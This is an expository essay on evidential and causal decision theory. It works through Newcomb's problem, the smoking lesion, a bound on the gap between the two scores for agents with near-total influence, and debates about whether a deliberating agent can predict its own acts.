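# Evidential and causal decision theory for agents whose acts largely determine what happens

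## The two theories and what near-total influence means

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it does not know everything relevant to the choice. The standard method is to list the possible results of each act, weight the value of each result by its probability, and choose the act with the highest weighted average. Evidential decision theory (EDT) and causal decision theory (CDT) both use this method but differ over which probabilities go into the average. EDT scores an act by how good the agent should expect the world to be given that it does the act, while CDT scores an act by what the act would bring about. The two theories rank acts the same way in most everyday choices. Their rankings differ when an act is a sign of something good or bad that it does not cause, and philosophers have argued over such cases since 1969.

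Most of that argument concerns agents with little control over the outcomes they care about. For example, someone picks up a box or lights a cigarette, but a fact that nobody can now change determines whether they end up rich or ill. Few authors have considered agents whose acts determine nearly everything they care about. It is not obvious that the two theories still disagree about what such agents should do, and finding out requires some definitions.

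### Acts, states and outcomes

A student is choosing between two acts, studying for an exam and not studying. Each leads to an outcome, such as passing after a dull week or failing after a pleasant one. An outcome's utility is a number that measures how much she wants it. The textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* gives utilities of 1 for studying and passing, −8 for studying and failing, 5 for passing without studying, and −2 for failing without studying. Her credence (the probability she assigns) for passing is 90% if she studies and 20% if she doesn't.

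Studying affects whether a student passes an exam, so she shouldn't treat passing as fixed when deciding whether to study. A tempting argument that makes this mistake appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*: studying is wasted effort if she will pass, and also if she won't, so she may as well stay in bed.

A state, in the sense needed here, is something that stands however the agent's choice turns out and whatever that choice causes. What stands in the student's case is the way her result depends on her work. Suppose, to keep it simple, that studying never hurts. Then her credences imply three states, and each act has a definite utility in each:

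| | Passes either way (0.2) | Passes only with study (0.7) | Fails either way (0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study | 1 | 1 | −8 |
| Don't study | 5 | −2 | −2 |

The weighted averages are 0.1 for studying and −0.6 for not studying, so she should study. The entry m(a,s) in such a table is the utility of act a in state s, or the expected utility if the outcome still depends partly on chance given a and s.

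### The two scores

Let P(s) be the agent's credence in state s, and P(s|a) its credence in s given that it does a, which is P(s and a) divided by P(a). The evidential and causal scores are then

V(a) = Σ P(s|a) · m(a,s)

U(a) = Σ P(s) · m(a,s)

where both sums run over all the states. The only difference is the weight on each state. If doing the act is no evidence about which state obtains, P(s|a) equals P(s) and the scores are the same, as the student's are on the natural reading of her story. If she believed that only gifted students ever bother to open a book, her own studying would be a sign that she belongs in the left-hand column, and V(study) would rise above U(study).

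Richard Jeffrey set out the evidential theory in *The Logic of Decision* (1965). The causal theory has several founders. In a 1972 letter, Robert Stalnaker suggested replacing the conditional probability of a state with the probability of a conditional, "if I did a, then s would obtain". Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed the idea in print in 1978 and called the two scores V, for an act's value as news, and U, for its efficacy. Lewis (1988), in *Causal decision theory*, first published in 1981, instead averaged over "dependency hypotheses", each a full account of how the things an agent cares about depend on what it does. The student's three columns are simplified dependency hypotheses, and the formula for U above is the one Lewis used.

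These versions sometimes disagree. Gallow, in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, traces the differences to how much each author takes to be determinate. Gibbard and Harper assume that there is always a fact about which outcome an act would lead to, and their rule gives bad results without that assumption. Suppose someone is offered a $1 bet on a coin for the price of $100, and there is no fact about how the coin would land. Then "I would lose $99" and "I would lose $100" both get credence zero, so the rule values the bet at zero, no worse than turning it down. Lewis assumes only that the chances are definite. When every act has a definite outcome, the two formulas give the same number.

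Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, puts the contrast in statistical terms. EDT evaluates an act by the average utility among agents who in fact do it, while CDT uses the average utility that would result if an outside intervention made every agent do it.

### Newcomb's problem

The case that led philosophers to distinguish the two theories came from the physicist William Newcomb, and Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take the opaque box alone or take both. A predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if it predicted she would take only that one, and left the box empty if it predicted she would take both. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) uses a version in which the predictor has been right 99% of the time.

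| | Million in the box | Box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Let utility be proportional to money. Given that she takes one box, the agent is 99% confident that the million is there, so V(one) = 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. Given that she takes both, she is 99% confident that the opaque box is empty, so V(both) = 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000. Taking one box therefore has a much higher evidential score.

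To calculate the causal score, let q be her credence that the million is in the box. Nothing she does can alter the contents, so the same q applies to both acts. U(one) is $1,000,000 × q, and U(both) is that amount plus $1,000, so taking both scores $1,000 higher whatever q is.

The 99% is more than the conflict needs. If the predictor is right with probability R about both kinds of chooser, V favours one box as soon as R exceeds 0.5005, because a slight edge multiplied by a million outweighs a thousand. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, exploits this to answer the complaint that the problem is science fiction. A predictor working from ordinary statistical patterns in people's histories and test results could do well enough to set V against U. Neal thinks the right choice in such a realistic set-up is to take both boxes. (Near-perfect prediction is another matter for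 Neal, since it would take a simulation of the agent's thoughts, and then the agent may be the simulation.)

By Neal's count, fifty-seven years of debate have produced no consensus. To see the case for taking both boxes, imagine a friend who can see into the opaque box. The friend would advise taking both, whether it is full or empty. The case for taking one box is that people who do so nearly always leave with a million, while people who take both nearly always leave with a thousand. Defenders of CDT answer that the one-boxers had better options to begin with. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* compares this to air travel, where business-class passengers are richer than economy passengers, but buying a business-class ticket doesn't make anyone rich. Yudkowsky and Soares don't accept that the game is rigged in this way. They argue that the predictor pays for the predicted choice regardless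 of the reasoning behind it, so anyone can get the million by predictably taking one box.

Apart from the argument that its followers end up richer, EDT is attractive because it relies on conditional probability, which is well understood, and does not have to explain causation, which is not. Lewis granted that EDT is simple and powerful, and that it does well enough whenever the causal relations are right for it, "as they very often are". But he objected that in Newcomb's problem it amounts to "an irrational policy of managing the news".

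An observation of Brian Skyrms's gives that charge some support. Suppose someone threatens to show the agent what is in the opaque box unless she pays $100,000. Once she had seen the contents she would take both boxes, so refusing to pay is evidence that the box is empty. If the predictor is 99% reliable here too, paying and then taking one box has a V of $890,000, against $11,000 for refusing, so the evidential agent pays to avoid seeing the contents before she chooses.

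### The smoking lesion

The two theories can disagree even without a predictor. Suppose that smoking does not cause cancer, and that the two are correlated because a lesion (in some versions a gene) causes both a taste for smoking and the disease. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* gives a worked version in which smoking without cancer has utility 1, abstaining without cancer 0, smoking with cancer −9 and abstaining with cancer −10. The agent's credence in cancer is 0.8 given that she smokes and 0.2 given that she abstains. Then V(smoke) = 0.8 × (−9) + 0.2 × 1 = −7 and V(abstain) = 0.2 × (−10) = −2, so by the evidential score she should give up a harmless pleasure. By the causal score she should smoke, since smoking is better by 1 whether or not she is going to fall ill. Sjölander points out that this is what statisticians call confounding, where a common cause produces a correlation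 that an intervention on smoking would not.

Most people find the evidential verdict odd here, including many who would take one box. Defenders of EDT reply with the "tickle defence". If the lesion works by producing a desire to smoke, the agent can notice that desire, which is already evidence that she will get cancer. Her credence in cancer is then the same whether she smokes or abstains, so smoking has the higher V after all. The defence depends on agents being able to detect the relevant causes in themselves, so it would not cover a lesion that influenced the decision without any inner sign.

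### How much the act controls

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the essential feature of Newcomb's problem is that an inferior act correlates with a good state that it does not causally promote. The stakes also differ in size. Switching acts changes the payoff by $1,000 if the contents of the opaque box are fixed, while changing the contents changes it by $1,000,000 if the act is fixed. Yudkowsky and Soares note the same pattern in their version of the smoking case, where a process that the act cannot affect determines the million-dollar part of the payoff and the agent chooses only whether to take a sure thousand. In this literature's standard example, then, the act has very little influence, and the state affects the payoff a thousand times as much.

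The larger of those two quantities is the residual spread, ε. An act's residual spread is the highest value of m(a,s) across the states minus the lowest, and a decision problem's is the largest residual spread of any available act. In Newcomb's problem ε is $1,000,000. The student's utility ranges from −8 to 1 if she studies and from −2 to 5 if she doesn't, so her ε is 9.

Utilities have no natural unit. Multiplying all of them by ten multiplies ε by ten and changes no choice, so calling ε small makes sense only by comparison with something. The sensible yardstick is how much the choice of act matters within a state, which is $1,000 in Newcomb's problem. An agent has near-total influence when ε is small beside that. (If no act made any difference, ε could be zero without the agent having any influence worth the name.)

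Suppose we change the smoking case so that a treatment prevents the cancer in all but one in ten thousand of the people who would otherwise get it, and the agent will receive it whether or not she smokes. The state is whether she would have fallen ill without treatment. If she smokes, her expected utility is 1 in the good state and 0.999 in the bad one; if she abstains, it is 0 and −0.001. The spread ε has dropped from 10 to 0.001, while smoking is still worth 1 more than abstaining in each state. This is an example of *uniform* near-total influence, in which the spread is small across every state. With the old credences, V(smoke) is now 0.9992 and V(abstain) is −0.0002, so EDT and CDT agree that she should smoke. Smoking is still as strong a sign of the lesion as before, but the lesion now has little effect on her expected utility.

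Now suppose that the treatment does nothing against one resistant form of the disease, and that the agent's credence in having that form is one in a million. If she has it, smoking is worth −9 and abstaining −10, so the spread across all the states is 10 again. Without that state, the spread is 0.001, as before. This is *typical* near-total influence, in which the residual spread is small except in a set of states whose total credence, η, is tiny. Most real cases of great control are presumably of this kind, because almost any plan could fail in some unlikely way. η is an unconditional credence, which matters because the evidential score uses credence given the act, and that can be higher for the same states.

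Whether the influence is uniform or only typical depends partly on what counts as chance. The treatment fails one time in ten thousand. If that failure is due to real chance, it enters m(a,s) as a small deduction and the influence is uniform. If there is already a fact about whether the treatment would work on this patient, as in Gibbard and Harper's version of CDT, then the failures are separate states with a small credence and a large loss, and the influence is only typical. The patient's prospects are the same under both descriptions, but only under the second could her act be evidence about the failure.

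### The future, and everything the agent values

Near-total influence is different from control over the future, because ε depends on what the agent values as well as on what it can do. Someone whose only concern this morning is which shirt to wear has near-total influence over everything he cares about, but almost no control over the world.

The reverse can happen too. Suppose the smoker controls everything from today onwards, so she will never get cancer, but she also cares whether her father, who died years ago of an undiagnosed illness, had cancer. His having had it counts for −10, so the residual spread is again 10. Her smoking is evidence that she carries the lesion and, if lesions run in families, that her father did too. If her credence that he had cancer is more than about ten percentage points higher given that she smokes than given that she abstains, V is again higher for abstaining.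 U is higher for smoking, because nothing she does now can affect whether he had cancer.

An agent may value things it cannot affect, most clearly the past, but also places too far away to reach and the choices of other agents who reason as it does. Control over the future therefore amounts to near-total influence only if the agent values nothing that its acts cannot change.

Three questions remain about an agent with near-total influence. How far apart can V and U be when ε is small everywhere, and when it is small only outside a set of credence η? When is each score defined, given that V divides by the agent's credence that it will do the act, and U needs an account of what the act would cause? Does the choice between V and U make any practical difference to people building AI systems, some of which may come to control a great deal?

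## How far the two scores can differ when the act fixes the outcome

The evidential and causal scores of an act average the same utilities with different weights. Subtracting one from the other therefore leaves only the difference in weights:

V(a) − U(a) = Σ P(s|a) · m(a,s) − Σ P(s) · m(a,s) = Σ [P(s|a) − P(s)] · m(a,s)

The bracket is the shift in the agent's credence in state s when it supposes that it does a. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2018) write both theories in this form in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*. They treat such a shift, in some state that the act does not cause, as the main structural requirement for a problem like Newcomb's. Yudkowsky and Soares note that the theories agree if the act causes every correlation between it and anything else.

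But the shift is only one of the two factors in the sum. The acts of an agent with near-total influence may be evidence of many things, but those things hardly affect what the agent gets.

### The bound

Both sets of credences add up to 1, so the total credence that some states gain equals the total that others lose. Adding the same amount to every m(a,s) therefore leaves the gap unchanged, so we can set the value of the act's worst state to 0. Every m(a,s) then lies between 0 and the residual spread, ε. The gap is largest when every state that gains credence is worth ε and every state that loses credence is worth 0. It then equals ε times the total credence gained, which is the *total variation distance* between P(·|a) and P, written D(a). If the values are reversed, the gap is −ε · D(a), so its size never exceeds ε · D(a).

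D(a) has a limit too, because the agent's credence in a state is an average over what it might do:

P(s) = P(a) · P(s|a) + [1 − P(a)] · P(s|not a)

Subtracting this from P(s|a) gives

P(s|a) − P(s) = [1 − P(a)] · [P(s|a) − P(s|not a)]

So D(a) is 1 − P(a) times the total variation distance between the agent's credences given a and given not a. No such distance is greater than 1. Hence

|V(a) − U(a)| ≤ ε · D(a) ≤ ε · [1 − P(a)]

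As ε falls to zero, so does the gap, however strongly the act correlates with the state. This is why the cancer treatment brought the two theories together about smoking. (If the influence is only typical, a rare state with a large loss pushes ε back up, and the bound is no longer much help.)

The factor 1 − P(a) is less expected. An agent that is certain to do a learns nothing by supposing that it will, so V(a) and U(a) are equal. If it hardly expects to do a, the supposition may change its credences a great deal, and the gap can come close to ε. If an agent facing Newcomb's problem with a 99% reliable predictor is 99% sure that it will take both boxes, its two scores differ by $9,800 for taking both boxes and by $970,200 for taking one.

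In that case the distance between the credences given the two acts is 0.98, and a perfect predictor would raise it to 1. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some theorists think that a completely reliable prediction makes one-boxing plainly rational, while Howard Sobel held that it does not change the character of the problem. The arithmetic doesn't show who is right, but it has no discontinuity as the distance rises from 0.98 to 1.

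Statisticians use the same bound when they want the average result if everyone took a treatment, but have data only on people who chose to take it. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) splits this average into a part from people who took the treatment, which can be calculated from the data, and a part from people who didn't, which cannot. If results must lie within a known range, the uncertainty in the average is the width of that range times the share of people who went untreated. Bellot (2026), in *A Graphical Criterion for Linear Causal Bounds*, gives the same width, 1 − P(X = x), for the probability of a result under treatment x. These are known as Manski bounds, after the economist Charles Manski.

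The first half of the bound has a counterpart in epidemiology. Arah (2026), in *Bounding the Risk Difference Bias Given Incomplete Parameters*, studies the error from ignoring a confounder, like the smoking lesion, when comparing exposed and unexposed people. The error is the sum, over the confounder's categories, of each category's effect on the risk times the difference in how common it is in the two groups. In one of Arah's examples, the three categories make up 50%, 40% and 10% of the exposed and 40%, 35% and 25% of the unexposed. The first two categories are more common among the exposed, by 0.10 and 0.05, so the error in the risk can reach 0.15. Arah warns against using only the larger difference, 0.10, which would understate the error. Likewise, when an agent has many states to consider, many small shifts can add up to a large D(a).

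### Comparing two plans

The choice depends on how the acts compare, so the gap between the two scores matters for every act. When there are only two acts, P(a) and P(b) add up to 1, so their gaps total at most ε · [1 − P(a)] + ε · [1 − P(b)] = ε. If one act leads by more than ε on either score, it also leads on the other. *A First Course in Causal Inference* gives the corresponding bounds on the difference between treating everyone and treating no one. These bounds are as wide as the whole range of results, and the textbook notes that they often include zero, which leaves open whether the treatment does any good.

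With more than two acts, the safe margin is 2ε, because an agent comparing two acts may expect to take a third. The two scores may then differ by nearly ε for each of the acts being compared, in opposite directions.

An example shows what can happen inside these margins. An agent has two plans, both of which work very well in either of two states:

| | State 1 | State 2 | Credence in state 1 given the plan |
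|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 100 | 99 | 0.1 |
| Plan B | 99.6 | 98.6 | 0.9 |

The agent thinks it is equally likely to adopt either plan, so its credence in state 1 is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.5. The causal scores are U(A) = 99.5 and U(B) = 99.1. The evidential scores are V(A) = 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 99 = 99.1 and V(B) = 0.9 × 99.6 + 0.1 × 98.6 = 99.5. CDT therefore recommends A and EDT recommends B, each by a margin of 0.4.

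This is a small-scale version of Newcomb's problem. Plan A is better by 0.4 in either state, just as taking both boxes is better by $1,000, but adopting it is evidence of the worse state. The residual spread is 1, and the credences conditional on the two plans differ by 0.8. The difference between the plans' scores can therefore change by at most 0.8 from one theory to the other, and here it changes by the full 0.8.

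If B instead pays 90 in state 1 and 89 in state 2, with the same credences, U(B) falls to 89.5 and V(B) to 89.9. Plan A then leads by 10 on the causal score and by 9.2 on the evidential one. The correlation still reduces A's lead by 0.8, but that is too little to change the ranking.

### When every plan is nearly perfect

Whether ε is small enough thus depends on the agent's other options. In the first version of the example, ε is 1 and the choice between A and B makes a difference of only 0.4 in each state, so by that standard the agent does not have near-total influence. Suppose it can also do nothing, which is worth 0 in both states, and its credence that it will do so is one in a million. The choice of act now makes a difference of about 100 within a state, and ε is a hundredth of that. Few people would deny that such an agent controls what happens to it. Yet the scores of A and B have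 barely changed, and the theories still disagree about which of the two to choose.

Percentages of utility mean nothing in themselves, because the zero point of a utility scale is as arbitrary as its unit. So the fact that both plans achieve about 99% of what is possible doesn't show that the disagreement is trivial. If we subtract 98 from each payoff of A and B and multiply the results by 1,000, plan A yields 2,000 or 1,000, and plan B yields 1,600 or 600. The decision problem is the same, but the difference between the plans no longer looks small.

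How much the difference matters depends on what the utilities represent. If utility is proportional to lives saved and 100 represents eight billion lives, then a difference of 0.4 is 32 million lives, and the spread between the states is 80 million.

More power doesn't necessarily make the two theories agree either. In the example, plan A's payoff falls short of 100 by 0 or 1, depending on the state, and plan B's by 0.4 or 1.4. Suppose the agent becomes better at putting things right, and every shortfall halves. The state now changes each plan's payoff by only 0.5, but A's lead over B also shrinks to 0.2 in each state, so the theories disagree exactly as before. They would still disagree after any number of further halvings. The disagreement ends only if the state's influence shrinks faster than the differences between the best plans, and it is hard to say in general whether it would. An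 agent with wide control can presumably reach much the same result in many ways, in which case its best plans are close together, but it may also be in a position where one plan is far better than the rest.

Exact agreement is even rarer when the agent has many options. For example, suppose an agent sets a dial with a thousand steps from 0 to 1. Setting it at x lowers utility by 10 · (x − 0.5)², a good state adds 1 to utility, and the agent's credence in the good state given x is x. Under CDT, the agent sets the dial at 0.5, where the loss is zero. Under EDT, the agent sets it at 0.55, because a setting slightly above 0.5 raises the credence in the good state and loses little utility. If the good state adds only 0.1, the EDT setting falls to 0.505, which is still above the CDT setting.

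The bound does limit the loss from following the wrong theory to a small multiple of ε. Suppose CDT picks act a and EDT picks act b. Then a's lead over b on U plus b's lead over a on V is at most 2ε (or ε if there are only two acts), so neither theory's choice can fall further than that below the best act on the other's score. In the dial example, EDT's choice falls short of the best act on U by 0.025 when ε is 1 and by 0.00025 when ε is 0.1. Someone unsure which theory is right can reasonably leave the question open if they are sure that ε matters less to them than the effort of settling it, but not if ε is 80 million lives.

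### Acts that change nothing

The bound assumes that the theories differ only through correlations between acts and states. Vassend disputes this in *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing* (*Ergo*, 2022), arguing that EDT goes wrong in ordinary cases with no such correlation, because under EDT an act is never optimal if the agent believes it has no influence on the desired outcome. If this were right, the theories could disagree where V − U ought to be zero. That would matter particularly for powerful agents, since their best option may sometimes be to do nothing.

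The main example is a computer that works well most of the time but occasionally freezes. Its owner knows nothing about computers and there is no repair shop nearby. It seems clear that she should leave it alone. She can see this without exact probabilities if she believes that leaving the computer alone won't affect how likely it is to work and that any attempt to fix it will make it less likely to work.

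Vassend argues that an evidential agent can't believe both that leaving something alone has no bearing on whether it works and that every way of tinkering with it makes it less likely to work. EDT represents an act's bearing on an outcome by conditional credence, so the natural way to express the first belief is P(works | leave alone) = P(works). The second is that P(works | tinker) < P(works) for each way of tinkering. But P(works) is an average of these conditional credences, weighted by how likely the agent is to do each act, and an average can't equal one of the numbers being averaged and be higher than all the others.

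Some philosophers deny that agents have credences about their own acts while they deliberate, and the proof is meant not to depend on whether they are right. It requires only that at least one assignment of probabilities to the acts would fit the agent's other credences. Vassend defends this requirement with the example of a student who thinks she has a 0.2 chance of passing if she studies, a 0.2 chance if she doesn't, and a 0.9 chance overall. Those credences are irrational whether or not she has any view about what she will do.

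The version of CDT that Vassend favours avoids the problem by treating an act as an intervention on a causal model. For example, a machine might work if and only if a switch matches a hidden part. The part is equally likely to be in either of two positions, and the switch follows it correctly 95% of the time. Forcing the switch into a position breaks its link to the part, so the chance that the machine works drops to 50%. Doing nothing leaves the model as it was, so the chance stays at 95%. Both beliefs are true because the original 95% describes the machine on its own, without averaging over what the agent might do.

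The proof is not quite sound. One step multiplies each inequality about tinkering by the probability of that way of tinkering, and if that probability is zero, both sides become zero and the inequality no longer holds. An owner who is certain she will leave her computer alone can therefore hold both beliefs without contradiction. (The paper takes conditional credences as basic, so they exist even for acts with zero probability.) The proof does show that an evidential agent with both beliefs must be certain that she won't tinker. That result is still awkward for somebody making up her mind, though it is weaker than the paper's.

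More importantly, EDT doesn't give bad advice in this example. In one passage the computer fails about once every three weeks, so if left alone it has about a 2/3 chance of getting through next week. Suppose that tinkering would cut this to 1/3, and that the owner thinks there is a 10% chance that she will tinker. Her overall credence that the computer will work is then 0.9 × 2/3 + 0.1 × 1/3, or about 0.63. Leaving it alone has the highest evidential score, 0.67. This choice raises her credence that the computer will work only because it rules out her tinkering. She can still believe that leaving a computer alone doesn't influence it, in the everyday sense of "influence".

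Vassend thinks this reply has a drawback, because the owner can no longer set her overall credence to 2/3, the frequency she has observed, and has to predict her own behaviour before she can forecast anything she might affect. But the observed frequency presumably comes from weeks in which nobody tinkered with the computer, so it estimates how the computer behaves when left alone. A neighbour betting on whether it will work next week would also allow for the chance that its owner tinkers with it.

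The paper also objects that if an evidential agent may get her conditional credences from anywhere, she could copy the causal ones, and the two theories would no longer differ. She could set her credence in cancer given smoking to whatever it would be if someone *made* her smoke. That would be cheating in the smoking case, where the observed frequencies conflict with that credence. In the computer case she doesn't need to copy anything, because experience of amateurs repairing machines directly supports the low credence.

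Lewis's version of CDT has the same difficulty as EDT. It weights each state by the agent's credence in it. In the computer case the owner's choice is no evidence about the state, so V and U are equal for every act. Her overall expectation is then an average of the causal scores too, and the score for leaving the computer alone can't both equal that average and exceed the score for every other act, unless she is certain to leave it alone. The interventionist version avoids the problem by keeping a separate set of probabilities for the undisturbed system.

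So the example gives no reason to think that the theories' advice differs where the formula makes their scores equal. It does highlight how much an agent's expectations depend on its predictions of itself, and this dependence grows with its influence. The computer's owner becomes about three percentage points less confident when she allows for her own meddling. An agent that thinks it is equally likely to carry out a plan worth about 100 or one worth about 0 has an overall expectation of about 50, although it is nearly certain that it won't get anything close to 50.

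## Acts the agent is certain it will not take

The link between an agent's expectations and its self-predictions runs both ways. Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, shows how to work back from credences about an outcome E to the credence in an act a:

P(a) = [P(E) − P(E|not a)] / [P(E|a) − P(E|not a)]

So if a is any evidence about E, the agent's credences about E determine its credence that it will do a. This hardly matters when the agent has little influence. A voter who gives her candidate a 50% chance if she stays at home and 51% if she campaigns can consider the race about even without any view on whether she will campaign. An engineer who alone controls the gates of a dam can't estimate the chance of a flood without a view on whether she will open them. Suppose the valley below floods with probability 0.999 if she opens the gates and 0.001 if she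 doesn't. If she is 90% confident of a flood, she must be just over 90% confident that she will open them. If her credence in a flood is only 0.001, she must be certain that she won't.

For an agent with near-total influence, being sure of almost any outcome it cares about amounts to being sure of its own act. But some philosophers think that an agent can't rationally predict an act while deciding whether to do it. Also, if the agent is certain that it won't do *a*, calculating the evidential score of *a* requires dividing by zero.

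### Whether a deliberating agent can predict itself

Isaac Levi's slogan is that deliberation crowds out prediction. Rabinowicz distinguishes two versions. The weak thesis is that an agent choosing between options doesn't give any of them a credence of zero or one. The strong thesis, which Levi and Wolfgang Spohn defend, is that the agent doesn't give them any credences.

By the formula above, the strong thesis also covers anything the options are evidence about. Hájek, in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, imagines choosing between holidays in Italy and Iraq when his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. If he can't have a credence about where he will go, he can't have one about whether she will worry. Hájek counts this against the thesis, though he admits that its defenders could accept it. They would have to accept more if the agent were powerful, because it would lose its credences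 about most of the future whenever it deliberated. But it would still have credences conditional on each act, and those are what it needs to choose.

Spohn's simplest argument is that a decision-maker doesn't use credences about her own acts. She picks the act she likes most, "be its probability as it may", so there is no reason to suppose that she has such credences. Rabinowicz replies that a useless credence may still be harmless. If she had good evidence this morning about what she would choose tonight, starting to deliberate doesn't undermine it. The credence may also be useful, since there is little point in considering an unattractive option that she is unlikely to take anyway. Spohn answers, Rabinowicz reports, that this treats decision theory as an account of how people deliberate, which it was never suited to be.

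Levi's main argument uses a bet. Suppose a diner prefers red wine to white and is offered a bet that pays $1 if she orders red. If she buys it for 99 cents and orders red, she is certain to gain a cent. The bet is worth buying at any price up to $1. So if her credence that she will order red equals the highest price she would pay, that credence is 1, however undecided she felt before the offer. By the weak thesis, white is then no longer an option for her. The same argument applies to any choice between a better and a worse option, so principles of rational choice would never rule out an available option. Levi avoids this result by denying that the diner has credences about her options.

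In *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, Levi (2007) grants that the argument depends on equating credences with betting rates. He allows that a deliberating agent could have some other kind of credence about its acts, but thinks such credences would be "a useless epiphenomenon".

Rabinowicz objects that wanting a combination is different from wanting each part of it. A driver stuck behind a slow vehicle may want to swerve and accelerate, but she won't want to accelerate if she doubts that she will swerve. Likewise, the diner may not want the bet if she doubts that she will order red. Levi answers that she controls both the order and the bet, which leaves no room for doubt. Rabinowicz concedes that deliberating agents have no betting rates for their own options, but he concludes that credences don't always correspond to betting rates. This seems the better conclusion. Hájek, for example,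 is almost certain that he will fall asleep tonight, but he would be much less certain if a million dollars depended on it. A bet that changes a credence measures it poorly, but this doesn't show that the agent had no credence before the bet was offered.

Hájek also questions the later steps. The diner may be certain that she will choose rationally and still need to work out which choice is rational. And being certain that she won't order a shot of petrol doesn't make her unable to order it.

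Huw Price argues that an agent has no evidence about its present choice from its own point of view, or that its authority over the choice overrides any such evidence. But Hájek, following James Joyce, argues that the agent is in a better position than onlookers to have a credence about its choice, because it knows its own inclinations and they do not. The two sides may be closer than they sound, since Liu and Price argue in *Ramsey and Joyce on deliberation and prediction* that much of the dispute is about words such as "belief" and "intention". Joyce holds that a free agent need not fit its beliefs about its own acts to the earlier evidence about them, and Liu and Price regard this as the thesis he rejects, stated in different words.

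The case for the strong thesis therefore looks weak, but the thesis is partly right. According to a reply quoted in *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019), it is always a fallacy to reason that one should do something because one is likely to do it. The remedy offered there is to keep an act's probability out of the calculation of its expected utility, which doesn't require denying that the act has a probability. EDT almost does this. P(a) appears in the definition of P(s|a), but changing P(a) needn't change P(s|a), as long as P(a) stays above zero.

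An evidential agent could even satisfy the strong thesis. Rabinowicz points out that it might have credences about consequences given acts and none about the acts themselves. But it would also have to avoid having credences about acts given consequences. Suppose an agent in Newcomb's problem thinks that the predictor is right about 99% of each kind of chooser, and also that 99% of full boxes go to people who take one box and 99% of empty boxes to people who take both. These figures are consistent only if she is exactly 50% confident that she will take one box.

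### An agent that already knows what it will do

Certainty about one's own acts may be harmful even if ordinary uncertainty about them is not. In 1990, Tomis Kapitan argued against the idea of an omniscient and omnipotent God because such a being could not deliberate. He held that an agent can deliberate only about what it regards as open, and that an act is open in this sense only if the agent's beliefs, taken together, do not settle whether it will perform the act. An omniscient being already knows everything it will do, so it has nothing to decide.

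In *Deliberators Must Be Imperfect*, Baker reports David Hunt's objection that the fact that someone will do something doesn't make it inevitable, so it is odd to require a rational agent to treat it as inevitable on learning it. Baker thinks the argument Hunt objects to can be repaired by asking how the agent knows. If the agent knows what it will do because it has just decided, its knowledge doesn't conflict with deliberation, since it came from deliberation. The conflict arises when the certainty has another source, such as a brain scan, an oracle or the laws of nature. An omniscient agent would have that kind of certainty about all its acts.

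Baker replies to Hunt that such an agent would have to reason like a fatalist. Suppose the agent is certain, on outside evidence, that it will do a. It can't give up this belief at will, and no further evidence could rationally change it. A perfectly coherent agent also can't decide to do b while certain that it will do a. The agent therefore can't decide to do b, which means b is not in its power.

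This argument seems to prove too much. A perfectly rational agent can't coherently decide on an act that it thinks is worse than another, so by similar reasoning it would have the power to do only what it thinks best. Baker accepts that perfectly rational agents cannot violate the norms of coherence. But most people would say that such an agent could do the worse thing, even though it won't.

Baker argues against the ethical theory that people have most reason to do what a fully informed and perfectly rational version of themselves would do or advise. Several ways of defending the idea of an omniscient agent do not help this theory. The agent could make all its decisions before becoming omniscient, but then those decisions would not be fully informed. It could instead set aside what it knows about its own acts, as people marking essays set aside what they know about the students. But people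 do that when the information is irrelevant or might mislead them, and on this theory nothing counts as irrelevant or misleading until the ideal agent has decided.

An agent with near-total influence can face the same difficulty without being omniscient. If a reliable oracle tells the engineer that the valley will stay dry tomorrow, she learns from an outside source that she won't open the gates. A computer program that finds a proof of its own output before comparing its options is in much the same position. Knowing its output is harmless if the program reaches that knowledge by comparing the options.

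### When deliberation removes the evidence

Self-prediction can also be used constructively. In *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, Huttegger (2023) assumes that agents can have credences about their own acts and studies how these change during deliberation. The idea comes from the tickle defence, which Ellery Eells extended from cravings to beliefs and desires in general. Any common cause of a rational agent's act and the predictor's forecast must influence the act through the agent's beliefs and desires. Once the agent knows those, its act gives no further evidence about what is in the opaque box, so EDT recommends taking both boxes.

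Brian Skyrms found a gap in this argument by modelling the deliberation. Let p be the agent's credence that it will take both boxes, which rises while V(both) is higher than V(one) and falls while it is lower. Let d be the amount by which the million is more likely given one box than given both. The difference between the scores is then

V(one) − V(both) = $1,000,000 · d − $1,000

so one box is ahead whenever d is above 0.001. Skyrms supposed that d shrinks to zero as the agent becomes certain of either act. For illustration, let d be 3.92 · p · (1 − p), which peaks at 0.98 when the agent is evenly divided. From there p falls, because one box has the higher score, and d falls with it. At a p of about 0.00026, d reaches 0.001 and the scores are equal. The agent stops there, 99.97% sure that it will take one box and unable to become certain.

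Huttegger asks why the agent should stop thinking at that point, when its act is still evidence about the box and there may be more to learn. In his model, d keeps shrinking as long as it is above zero, whatever the value of p. The agent may lean towards taking one box at first, but once d drops below 0.001 it shifts towards taking both, and it ends up certain that it will do so.

Much of this result follows from the assumption that deliberation removes the correlation, since V and U differ only because of that correlation. The model also shows that an agent can reach this point by ordinary evidential reasoning without getting stuck on the way. Huttegger restricts the reconciliation to agents who act "with integrity", meaning that only their credences, their utilities and the decision rule they endorse influence their choice. An agent who thinks that the predictor understands its decision-making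 better than it does itself may still take one box. Lewis had similarly objected to Eells that a decision theory should also guide people whose self-knowledge is incomplete. Huttegger answers that a comparison between two theories should use the best version of each.

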